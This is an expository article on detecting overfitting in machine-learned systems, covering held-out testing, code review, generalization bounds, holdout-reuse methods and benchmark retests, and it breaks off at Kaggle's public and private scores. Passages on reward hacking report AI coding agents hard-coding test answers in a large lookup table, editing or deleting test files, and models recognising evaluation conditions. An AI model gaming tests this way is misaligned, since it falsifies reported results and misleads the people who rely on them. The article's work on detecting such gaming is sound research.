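# Detecting overfitting in machine-learned systems: held-out testing compared with review of code and models

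## What overfitting is and where one can look for it

A system overfits when it performs better on the cases used to build or choose it than on the wider set of cases they represent. The textbook example is a curve with so many adjustable parameters that it passes through every point in a data set, noise included, and then predicts new points badly. The system may also be a neural network trained on labelled photographs, or a program that a language model revised until it passed a set of automated tests. Either way, the developer has a good score and wants to know whether the system will do as well on other cases.

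One way to detect overfitting is to run the system on cases that were not used to develop it and compare its scores with those on the cases that were. Another is to examine the source code, the record of how the system was developed, or the weights of a trained network. These approaches require different knowledge and miss different faults.

### Two small examples

Suppose a programmer writes a leap-year function that returns true whenever the year is divisible by 4. The function passes all the visible tests (tests that the system, or whoever selects it, can see or receive scores on), which cover 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024. But in the Gregorian calendar, century years are not leap years unless they are divisible by 400, so the function is wrong for 1900 and 2100. A reader who knows this rule can see the error immediately without running the code.

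The other example is a spam filter. It scores each incoming message between 0 and 1 and moves the message to the junk folder if the score exceeds a cut-off. Its developer labelled 200 messages by hand, tried many cut-offs on them and kept 0.37, which made the fewest mistakes. The code does not show whether 0.37 will work as well on new mail. Such an exact number may make a careful reader suspicious, but the line of code would be the same if 0.37 were the best cut-off for all mail.

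### Population score, sample score and gap

Write f for the system, z for a case and s(f, z) for the score that f earns on z, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The population is the whole set of cases the system is for. The population score is the score one expects on a case Z drawn at random from it:

S(f) = E[s(f, Z)]

The sample score is the average over the n cases that somebody used to build or select the system:

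Ŝ(f) = [s(f, z₁) + … + s(f, zₙ)] / n

The generalization gap is the difference:

G(f) = Ŝ(f) − S(f)

Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses losses, where lower is better, so it reverses the subtraction, taking loss on the population minus loss on the sample. The two versions give the same number when each prediction is scored as simply right or wrong.

If the population for the leap-year function is a full 400-year cycle, the function errs on three years, so its population score is 99.25%. Its sample score is 100%, which makes the gap 0.75 percentage points. If the program only ever handles the years 1901 to 2099, the same function has no gap, because all of those years follow the divisible-by-4 rule. Judging overfitting therefore requires first settling which cases the system is for. The spam filter's population is future mail, which nobody can list,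 so its population score stays unknown.

People usually work with an estimate called the measured gap, which is the visible score minus the score on held-out tests. Held-out tests are kept from the system and from everyone who selects among versions of it. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) uses training accuracy minus test accuracy. For programs written by AI agents, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses the pass rate on a visible test suite minus the pass rate on a hidden one. Any estimate carries chance error, and with few tests the error can be larger than the gap.

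A system can be useful despite a gap between its training and test accuracy. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* reports on a neural network trained without the usual safeguards against overfitting on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. The network fitted all 50,000 training pictures and still classified about 86% of the test pictures correctly, a gap of about 14 points. When experimenters replaced the training labels with random ones, the algorithm again fitted all the training pictures, but test accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing. The algorithm was the same in both experiments, so reading it could not have shown whether the gap would be 14 points or 90.

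### Three things a system can overfit to

The most familiar kind of overfitting is to the training examples. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) measures it as training accuracy minus test accuracy and notes that deep networks usually reach 100% training accuracy. Developers expect some of this overfitting and keep a test set to detect it.

A system can also overfit to that test set if its developers repeatedly use the scores to choose among versions. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen even if no test case enters the training data. Each time a developer keeps a version because its score rose, the choice favours luck on those particular cases as well as real quality. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) places the turning point where a team modifies its model because of an earlier held-out score. From then on, the tests count as visible ones.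 The spam filter is a small example. It may have learned its scoring from thousands of other messages, but its cut-off was chosen using the 200.

Adaptive overfitting is easy to overlook because the usual check doesn't detect it. *GeNeX* (2026) points out that a model that has memorised its training data does badly on the validation set (the set developers use to compare versions), whereas a model overfitted to the validation set looks best on that set and fails only on data that nobody has used.

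The size of the effect depends on how hard somebody searches. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 settings of quantities such as the learning rate, picked one winner by validation score and another by test score, and compared the two on the test set. Choosing by test score gave a statistically significant advantage on every benchmark. The advantage was mostly small, and in 48% of the runs on CIFAR-10 it was zero, nearly always because both methods had picked the same setting. Trying 30 settings is ordinary tuning, whereas Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a much harder search. They gave AI research agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score above all else. At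 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data.

Finally, a system can overfit to the recognisable conditions of an evaluation. Suppose all the test mail reaches a spam filter through one account, and the filter has come to treat that account more strictly than others. Fresh messages sent through the same account would produce the same inflated score, because the filter responds to the account. The problem is more serious when a language model recognises that it is being tested. Adding held-out cases of the same kind does not help. A tester has to remove the conditions that reveal the test, or look inside the system for that recognition.

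### Failures that look similar

Several other faults produce disappointing results in use. The table gives the typical pattern of scores for each.

| Fault | Visible tests | Held-out tests from the same source | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | low | low | low |
| Overfitting to the visible tests | high | low | low |
| Overfitting to the conditions of the evaluation | high | high | low |
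| Distribution shift | high | high | low |
| Leakage into the held-out tests | high | high | low |
| Wrong program, edited test file | high as reported, low on a clean copy | low | low |

Incompetence is common and easy to recognise. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 145 clearly specified programming problems. Depending on the agent, 21% to 37% of the submissions were honest attempts that were wrong.

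Three rows of the table have the same scores and different causes, so telling them apart takes knowledge of the data. Distribution shift means that the population itself has changed: the spam filter was sound for last year's mail and the spammers have moved on. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, show how to set this apart from overfitting when somebody builds a new test set. Let L be the error rate, S the old test set, S′ the new one, and D and D′ the populations behind them. Then

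L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which is overfitting to the old test set. The second is the distribution gap. The third is chance error in drawing the new set. Recht and colleagues call only this third term the "generalization gap", which is narrower than the use above. They see no clear way to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap for a single model. Comparing many models offers a way, because later models have usually had more tuning on the same test set, so their scores should drop more on the new one if overfitting is to blame.

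Leakage is information that a model receives in training or evaluation but would not have in use. *ReuScope* (2026) looks for it in an image-classification challenge, Capsule Vision 2024, by searching the training and validation sets for identical files, pictures from the same video and near-duplicates. Such overlap could let a model score well by memory, but it does not prove that the model did so, and *ReuScope* expressly does not claim that the reuse inflated any scores. Contamination is leakage in which the training data contain test items or their answers. The documentation of the language model *Olmo 3* (2025) treats the search for contamination as approximate text matching, with the added difficulty of distinguishing a passage copied from a test from one that only shares a source with it.

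Reward hacking means raising a measured score by means that defeat the purpose of the measure. It partly overlaps with overfitting. Hard-coding, which is writing the answers to particular tests into a program, is both. In an extreme example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent asked for a compiler delivered a 2,900-line lookup table that memorised the test inputs. Editing the test file is reward hacking but not overfitting, because the program is as bad on the visible cases as on any others and only the reported score is false. In one run that Gabor and colleagues describe, Google's Gemini agent altered the test script even though its program was also correct by the original script, so there was no gap to measure. Copying a published reference solution is similar, since the copied program will normally pass held-out tests as well.

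Overfitting also occurs without hacking, as with the developer who chose 0.37 and did nothing improper. Heuristic solutions, programs that use a partial rule which happens to fit many tests, fall between the two. Gabor and colleagues describe a program that solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed answer for large ones, which they class as undesirable but not as clear reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues are less cautious and count any positive gap as reward hacking. Their hidden tests combine features that the visible tests check one at a time, because, they argue, the specification requires every combination. But combinations are harder, so a program whose author had never seen the visible tests might well show a gap too. The gap therefore shows that the visible score overstates the program's quality, but not whether anybody gamed the tests.

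### What one can inspect

Outcomes are the most direct place to look for overfitting. The inspector needs cases from the right population, the correct answer to each, and assurance that nobody has used them before, but does not need to know how the system works. For example, Gabor and colleagues removed 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten tests, and did not tell the agents.

Inspecting source code requires the opposite kind of knowledge. The inspector doesn't run the program but must know what it should do, as with the leap-year rule. The inspector may be a person, a static analysis tool (software that examines code without running it) or an LLM judge (a large language model asked to classify what it is shown). In *EvilGenie*, the judge received the problem statement and the final program, and labeled the program a reward hack, a heuristic solution or a legitimate attempt.

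To judge a change, one needs the earlier version and the reason for the edit. Suppose a test for 1900 fails and the programmer adds a line that returns "no" for the year 1900. The new function is right about one more year than the old one, yet the edit is plainly hard-coding. A script can flag any edit to the test files if it has a list of files that were off limits, but it cannot judge the edit's purpose. In six of Gabor and colleagues' runs, for example, Gemini deleted a test file, apparently as routine cleanup, and its solution was correct each time.

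A transcript records the commands a developer or agent ran, the files they opened and the scores they requested. It can show that someone tried a hundred cut-offs before settling on 0.37, which the finished code does not show. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of reward hacking by AI agents, gives its judges the read and write records, the calls to the scoring program, the final code, and recomputed visible and held-out scores. Anyone reviewing a transcript also has to know what was allowed. The judge's instructions in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), for example, allow an agent to look up the knowledge it needs to work out a task but forbid it to look up the task's answer.

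A trained network's weights are its stored numbers, and its activations are the intermediate values it computes for a given input. Examining them for overfitting requires access to the model and a tested way of recognising a memorised case in those numbers.

### Detection as classification

Whatever the inspector examines, they can wrongly flag a sound system as overfitted (a false positive) or pass an overfitted system as sound (a false negative).

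Gabor and colleagues observed both. Their held-out tests flagged legitimate programs that had missed a single edge case or ran too slowly, and passed three heuristic solutions because the hidden tests were no more thorough than the visible ones. One of their LLM judges, GPT-5, raised only one false alarm on the clearly specified problems, mistaking a legitimate program for a heuristic one because the code contained an adjustable parameter. A judge of that kind might flag the spam filter because of its 0.37, but it would be a matter of luck whether the judge was right.

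Counting a method's errors requires knowing which programs are actually overfitted, and that knowledge is seldom complete. Gabor and colleagues reviewed the flagged programs by hand and only spot-checked the rest, so an overfitted program that every method missed would probably not appear in their counts.

Overall accuracy is a poor summary when faults are rare. *EvilGenie* compared judges on 308 submissions, of which 12 were reward hacks, so a judge that passed everything would have been right 96% of the time. Sensitivity, the share of faulty systems that a method flags, and specificity, the share of sound ones that it passes, are more informative. Bertran and colleagues tested a method that condenses an agent's strategy into a prompt of a few dozen tokens (word fragments) and gives it to a fresh agent, which rebuilds the model with the training data but no access to the validation set.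 If the original model's advantage disappears in the rebuilt one, it was probably specific to the validation set. The method reached a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%.

Those figures are good for an experiment in which more than a third of the checkpoints were overfitted. But if only ten of 1,000 systems were overfitted, the same rates would produce ten correct flags and about 89 false ones.

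## What theory says tests and code reading can show

Before running a held-out test, a tester can calculate the chance that it will give a misleading score or miss a fault. The calculation needs only the number of test cases and how the tester sampled them. Code reading has no such formula, although mathematicians have proved several results about what a reader can and cannot determine from a program's text.

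### How many held-out cases a tester needs

Suppose a tester draws n cases independently and at random from the population and runs a finished system on them. Write H for the average score. If each case scores between 0 and 1, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how often H strays from the population score S(f) by ε or more:

P(|H − S(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For a margin of 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, set ε = 0.03 and the right-hand side to 0.05. Then n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.03²), or about 2,050 cases. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases, and with only ten cases the margin is 43 points. Because the inequality holds for every system and every population, it can require more cases than a particular system needs. If the true score is near 90%, the normal approximation gives about 385 cases for the same 3-point margin.

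The margin of error for H also applies to the measured gap between the visible and held-out scores, because the visible score is known exactly and all the chance error comes from the held-out score. With 2,050 held-out cases, a measured gap of 5 points is good evidence of a real gap, but a gap of 2 points could be chance.

The margin depends on the cases being independent. Suppose the 2,050 cases are ten questions on each of 205 documents, and a system that misreads a document gets all ten wrong. The tester then has only 205 independent cases, and the margin grows to about 9.5 points.

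Often the tester only wants to know whether the system has a fault at all. If a fault affects a share q of the inputs, one random test misses it with probability 1 − q, and n tests all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so at least one test exposes it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs affected | Chance that 10 tests expose it | Chance that 100 tests expose it | Tests needed for 95% |
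|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.75% (the leap-year function) | 7% | 53% | 398 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

A lookup table of answers to the visible tests fails on nearly all other inputs, so one or two held-out tests expose it. Subtler faults can easily go undetected by the ten or fewer tests per problem that Gabor and colleagues hid from their coding agents. Most faults that ten tests miss barely change the average score, but a rare error can still have serious consequences.

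The leap-year function also shows how inefficient random testing can be. Testing 398 randomly chosen years gives a 95% chance of catching the error, while testing all 400 years in a calendar cycle is certain to catch it. Someone who knows the century rule needs to test only 1900.

### Choosing the best of many scores

Hoeffding's inequality covers a single system that the developer chose before seeing any held-out scores. If the developer tries many systems and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that score is too high on average.

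If 100 programs answer the same 500 yes-or-no questions by coin toss, each has a true accuracy of 50%, but chance spreads their scores around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.24 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best program's expected score is about 55.6%. On fresh questions, its expected score is 50%. With 10,000 programs, the expected top score is about 58.6%. The inflation is smaller if the programs tend to fail on the same questions, as variants of one program usually do.

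*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper about the public rankings in machine-learning competitions, gives the correction for k candidates that the developer chose without looking at the test data. The chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k exp(−2nε²), which is k times the limit for one candidate. The number of test cases needed, n, grows slowly with k. Keeping all the scores within 3 points at 95% confidence takes about 4,610 cases for 100 candidates and about 9,730 for a million.

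This correction fails once the developer uses earlier scores to design the next candidate. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits many random lists of yes-or-no answers, throws away those that score below 50%, and takes the majority answer to each question among the rest. Each remaining list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. On the 500 questions above, 100 random lists would combine into one that scores about 60%, compared with 55.6% for the best single list. The false gain from this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n), whereas picking the best of k fixed candidates gains only about √(ln k / n).

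Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 hidden labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The final list scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but about 50% on the other 8,000.

An honest analyst can overfit to a held-out set by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases. Each case had 10,000 numerical attributes and a yes-or-no label, all random noise, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, used the held-out set to confirm them, and built a classifier from the 500 strongest. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets. The held-out score was too high because the analyst had already used the same cases to choose the attributes.

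After b bits of feedback, an analyst may have seen any of 2ᵇ sequences of answers, each of which may lead to a different program. The analyst's strategy determines all of these programs in advance, so the correction for k candidates applies with k = 2ᵇ, and the margin grows roughly with √b. A tester who wants to reuse held-out cases should therefore release as little information about them as possible.

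### Two ways to reuse held-out tests

Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout does this with an algorithm named Thresholdout. The analyst can do anything with the training set but reaches the held-out set only through the algorithm. Its operator chooses a tolerance, such as 4 points, and a budget of corrections. Each time the analyst proposes a model, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It computes the model's average score on the training set and on the held-out set.
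2. It compares the difference with the tolerance, to which it has added some random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out score with fresh noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single held-out case on the answers, a property called differential privacy. This makes it hard for an analyst to tune a model to individual cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a rival method, treats this limit on corrections, and therefore on bad hypotheses, as the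 main weakness of theirs.

In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout's reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points, the tolerance Dwork and colleagues had set. When they gave 20 of the attributes a weak but real link to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

With the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem, however, the proven guarantee requires about 15 million held-out cases to answer 100 questions to within 3 points at 95% confidence, even if the budget allows only one correction. Using a separate fresh set for every question would take about 460,000 cases in total. Dwork and colleagues do not intend the proof's settings for direct use and chose looser ones for their experiment, so the evidence that the looser settings work comes from the simulation rather than the theorem.

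Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, has a narrower aim. A public ranking needs only the best score so far, so the organiser can withhold everything else. The procedure is short:

1. The organiser chooses a step size, say 1 point.
2. When an entry arrives, the organiser computes its score on the held-out cases.
3. If the score beats the published best by more than the step, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it as the new best.
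4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best, and the entrant does not find out how close the new entry came.

With 1-point steps, the published score can rise only about 100 times, no matter how many entries arrive, so a record of the feedback takes few bits. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the published score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k entries and n cases. They also describe a version that needs no preset step. It compares each new entry with the best earlier entry case by case and requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference. Under the majority-vote attack, this version's published score stayed close to the true score.

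They also ran the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition on the website Kaggle, and it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does no harm in ordinary use, but not that it prevents overfitting.

One weakness of the Ladder is that an entrant can open several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of cases it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. In *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), Hardt added randomness to the method and improved the error rate from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). With 10,000 cases, and ignoring constants, the error falls from 4.6 points to 2.5.

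Bertran and colleagues reduced the feedback further, telling their AI research agents only whether each model improved on the best so far. With 5,000 validation cases, at most 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. All the margins hold together with 95% confidence. A single model chosen in advance would have a margin of 1.9 points, so adaptive search widens the margin by less than 3 points here. The agents performed at least as well as those that received full numerical scores.

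All these guarantees cover the worst case. How much ordinary reuse has harmed real benchmarks is a question for retests on new data.

### What the text of a program leaves open

None of the calculations so far uses the program's code. One can argue that reading the code could never replace them, because the gap G(f) = Ŝ(f) − S(f) depends on the sample and the population as well as the program, and the reader has only the program.

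The gap depends on the sample as well as the population. The leap-year function's gap of 0.75 points disappears if the program never handles 1900 or 2100. If somebody adds 1900 to the four visible tests, the sample score drops to 80% and the gap becomes −19.25 points, although the code is the same.

The argument is correct for a reader who has only the code. But most readers also have a specification, which gives them information about the population by stating what inputs the program must handle and what it should return for each. Someone who knows the Gregorian rule and that every year counts equally can work out the leap-year function's population score without running a test, whereas ten random tests would most likely have found nothing wrong.

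A proof that a program returns the specified output for every input it must handle guarantees a population score of 100%, however often each input occurs, and the score on any sample will be the same. Finding a fault gives less information, because its effect on the score depends on how often the affected inputs occur. For example, the error in 1900 matters to a genealogist but not to a hotel that takes bookings for next year.

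The spam filter has no specification from which to derive the right cut-off, so a reader can check only the code around the 0.37. Many learned systems contain both ordinary code that a specification covers and fitted numbers that it does not.

How a developer chose a program affects how strongly its test score counts as evidence. Suppose two developers end up with identical spam filters, one by guessing a cut-off of 0.37 and the other by trying 100 cut-offs. The filters will do equally well on future mail and have the same score on the 200 labelled messages, but the second developer's score is weaker evidence because it is the best of 100. A coin-tossing program named in advance would score 55.6% or more on 500 questions less than 1% of the time, while the best of 100 such programs would do so about half the time.

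A record of the attempts therefore helps an inspector decide how far to trust a score, but the attempts themselves do not change how good the program is. Once somebody has tested the program on enough fresh cases, the number of earlier attempts no longer matters for judging it.

### Clearing a program by its length

A program's length limits the gap between its error on training data and its error on new data, even without a specification. There are few short programs, so it is unlikely that any of them fits a large random sample by luck.

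To make this exact, choose a way of writing programs as strings of bits in which no program is the beginning of another. If one adds up 2^(−bits) over all programs, the total is then at most 1, a fact called the Kraft inequality. Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and give each program a share δ × 2^(−bits) of it. Applying the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality to every program with its own share gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program f satisfies

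G(f) ≤ √[(bits × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

With n = 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, a program of 800 bits (100 characters at eight bits each) has a gap of at most about 17 points. For 8,000 bits, the limit is about 53 points. Beyond roughly 28,800 bits, or 3,600 characters, the limit exceeds 100 points and rules nothing out. Short programs that make no mistakes on the sample have a tighter limit. For programs with no such mistakes, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a version in which the error rate is at most (bits × ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, which is 5.6% for the 800-bit program.

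Whether an expression is short enough for the bound to be useful depends on the sample size. The expression in the leap-year function is about 20 characters long, but with only four visible tests the bound is several hundred percentage points, which is too large to be informative. The bound also assumes that the tests were drawn at random, and these were picked by hand.

The developer must also fix the encoding before anyone sees the data. Otherwise one could invent a programming language in which a single symbol stands for a table of all the test answers, and every overfitted program would be short. The same trick works in an ordinary language if a two-line program imports a library that somebody wrote after seeing the tests, so an inspector has to count the library's length too.

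If the training data and any random choices are fixed, the training script determines the trained model, so a short script limits how far the model can overfit to a separate validation set. The model can still overfit to the training examples, because its weights can store them.

A low bound can show that a program has not overfitted much, but a high bound does not show that it has, because the program may be longer than it needs to be. An 8,000-bit program may behave exactly like an 800-bit one and differ only in its long variable names and comments. The relevant length is that of the shortest description that would produce the same behaviour, which is usually hard to find. Bertran and colleagues looked for it by experiment. One of their agents developed a language model with about 30 non-default design choices, and fresh agents could reproduce its performance from a 16-token prompt. With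 eight tokens, performance collapsed. The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result might suggest. For a 32-token prompt, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 5,000 validation cases, their formula gives a margin of about 19 percentage points, and it covers the rebuilt model, not the original.

One problem is that the formula treats every string of tokens as equally likely. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) instead used a language model to measure length. A prompt with probability P under the language model has a length of −log₂ P bits, so ordinary English counts as shorter than gibberish. They applied this to text prompts that turn CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, into an image classifier. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs, they guaranteed an error rate of at most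 32%, within 6 points of the actual test error. Two earlier bounds for neural networks, which also set up the encoding without using the data, were 93% and 96.5%. The new guarantee takes CLIP as given and covers only the choice of prompt. If CLIP's training data had contained the ImageNet sample, the condition that everything be fixed beforehand would fail.

With less data the bounds are looser. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, optimised prompts for detecting hate speech with 150 to 300 labelled comments. They measured each prompt's length with a language model that had first read a short description of the task, so prompts suited to the task counted as shorter. Their best bound put the error below 46.8%, while the actual test error was 11.2%. Another prompt, optimised for accuracy alone, was a long sentence listing race, religion and other characteristics.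 Its bound was 163%, or 95% after an adjustment for the number of examples, so the theory offered almost no assurance about it. Yet its test error was 14.1%, about the same as the 14.5% of a simple handwritten question, so a reviewer would have been wrong to reject it for its length.

Language models have so many weights that their raw descriptions are very long. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the first bounds for these models that rule anything out. The researchers trained only a small set of numbers, which a fixed formula expands into adjustments to the starting weights, and then compressed the result. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extends the approach to larger models by counting tokens instead of whole documents as data points. In both cases the guarantee applies to the compressed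 model. More compression reduces the length term in the bound but can raise the error on the training text, so the researchers have to balance the two.

There is also some direct evidence that shorter programs generalise better. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model wrote programs to predict how people and software agents would act in two simulated environments. Shorter programs tended to be more accurate, even though the method did not reward brevity. This is a correlation, and it may arise because simpler behaviour is easier both to describe and to predict.

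### What no general tool can decide

To learn more than an upper limit on the gap, a reader has to work out what the program does. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can always tell from the text which programs have it. No algorithm can therefore always tell whether a program is correct for every year. Supplying a correct reference program does not remove the difficulty, because no algorithm can always tell whether two programs are equivalent, meaning that they always give the same output.

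No tool can always tell whether a program has overfitted, meaning that it passes its visible tests but fails on other inputs. To prove this, suppose such a tool exists. Take any program P and write a new program Q around it. When the input is a visible test, Q returns the stored answer. For any other input, Q runs P, ignores the result and then computes the right answer. Q always passes the visible tests. On other inputs it is correct if P eventually stops, and it never answers if P runs for ever. We could therefore use the tool on Q to find out whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so the tool cannot exist.

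The result rules out a tool that is right about all programs, but a tool can be useful without meeting that standard. It may answer "don't know" for some programs, or it may make errors in one direction only. Some static analysers for C, for example, list every division by zero that could happen when the program runs, along with some that could not.

The correctness of many individual programs is also easy to decide. For the leap-year function, which contains no loop, checking one full calendar cycle is enough. Properties of the program text are decidable too, such as whether an edit changed a test file. A script can always determine whether a program contains the visible test inputs as constants, but not always whether those constants affect the output.

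If a program has finitely many possible inputs and a time limit, one could in principle run it on all of them. This is rarely practical. For example, a function of two 64-bit integers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs.

A short program can be hard to analyse. For example, a few lines of code can take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until the result is 1. As of 2026, nobody knows whether this loop ends for every starting number. The Occam bound applies to a program containing this loop just as it does to any other short program, because the bound depends only on length and sample size.

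Random testing avoids the problem in a similar way. Hoeffding's inequality applies even to programs that nobody understands, provided the tester counts runs that exceed the time limit as failures. Some uncertainty remains, because a fault that affects one input in 1,000 has a 5% chance of going undetected in 2,995 random tests.

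## Retesting models on newly built test sets

To measure how much overfitting the routine reuse of benchmarks has caused, researchers build a new test set after the models are fixed, following the same procedure used for the old set. They run the models on it without retraining and compare the scores with those on the old set. Memorised answers to the old items do not help a model with the new ones, and neither does having been selected for a lucky score on the old set.

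It is difficult, however, to repeat exactly the procedure used to build the original test set. If the new items are slightly harder, scores fall even when no model has overfitted. Researchers therefore also look at which models' scores drop, by how much, and whether the ranking changes.

### The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had been tuning models on for almost ten years. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the originals came from. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* explains that the labels in Tiny Images, which are finer than CIFAR-10's, let them match the mixture of subjects within each class. Two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they collected pictures that users of the photo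 site Flickr had uploaded at about the same time as the originals. They paid crowd workers to pick those that matched each label, and kept 10,000.

Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where sampling error was only about 1 point. The best ImageNet model's accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

If adaptive overfitting had caused these drops, the later models should have suffered most, and the new scores would level off when plotted against the old ones. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The ranking hardly changed, and the new scores rose faster than the old ones:

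CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points

ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A slope of 1.69 means that each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test came with about 1.7 points on the new one. The improvements were therefore real, although the models scored lower on the new pictures than on the old ones.

A slope above 1 may look odd, but a harder test can produce it. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each classifier has a skill s and the difficulty of the pictures follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier's accuracy is then

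Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, the number inside Φ falls by the same amount for every classifier. That costs a strong classifier fewer percentage points than a weak one, because Φ flattens out near 100%. A fixed loss of 0.45 comes close to the new CIFAR-10 scores across the whole range:

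| Classifier | Old test | New test | Predicted from a loss of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment (the best) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 84.8% |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Random features (not a deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

Since the 0.45 comes from these same scores, the match shows only that extra difficulty is enough to explain the drops. Recht and colleagues also say they cannot exclude a kind of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount. Ruling that out would require a second test set drawn at random from the original pool and kept secret for years, and they knew of none for either benchmark.

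"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (Recht et al., 2019) shows how easily a test set's difficulty can change. The researchers recorded each picture's selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who picked it as an example of its label. They then built three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of candidates. On the set with an average selection frequency of 0.73, close to the original's 0.71, the models' accuracy was about 12 points lower than on the original test set. At 0.85 the average drop was about 3 points, and at 0.93 the models scored 2 points higher than on the original.

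The match between 0.73 and 0.71 was misleading. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out that only about ten workers had judged each picture, so each measured frequency depended considerably on chance. They compare this to matching fair coins with trick coins that always land heads. If each coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in 1,024 lands heads every time and passes for a trick coin. In the same way, some ambiguous Flickr pictures got high frequencies by chance and entered the new test as matches for clearer ImageNet pictures.

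Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture from both sets to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained, plus or minus 1.5. Those 3.6 points include any effect of adaptive overfitting, along with the effects of all other differences between the two sets.

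Recht and colleagues suggest that so much reuse of the test sets led to so little overfitting because researchers may behave rather like Blum and Hardt's Ladder, building only on clear improvements. Another possible explanation is that the models resemble one another, so the one with the best test score is less likely to have been chosen by luck. The CIFAR-10 networks did share many errors, but Recht and colleagues consider the evidence for either explanation limited.

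### Public and private scores on Kaggle

The competition website Kaggle avoids having to rebuild a test by randomly dividing each test set into a public and a private part, normally of equal difficulty. Entrants submit predictions for the whole set without knowing which cases belong to which part. They see their public scores throughout the competition, while the private scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winners.

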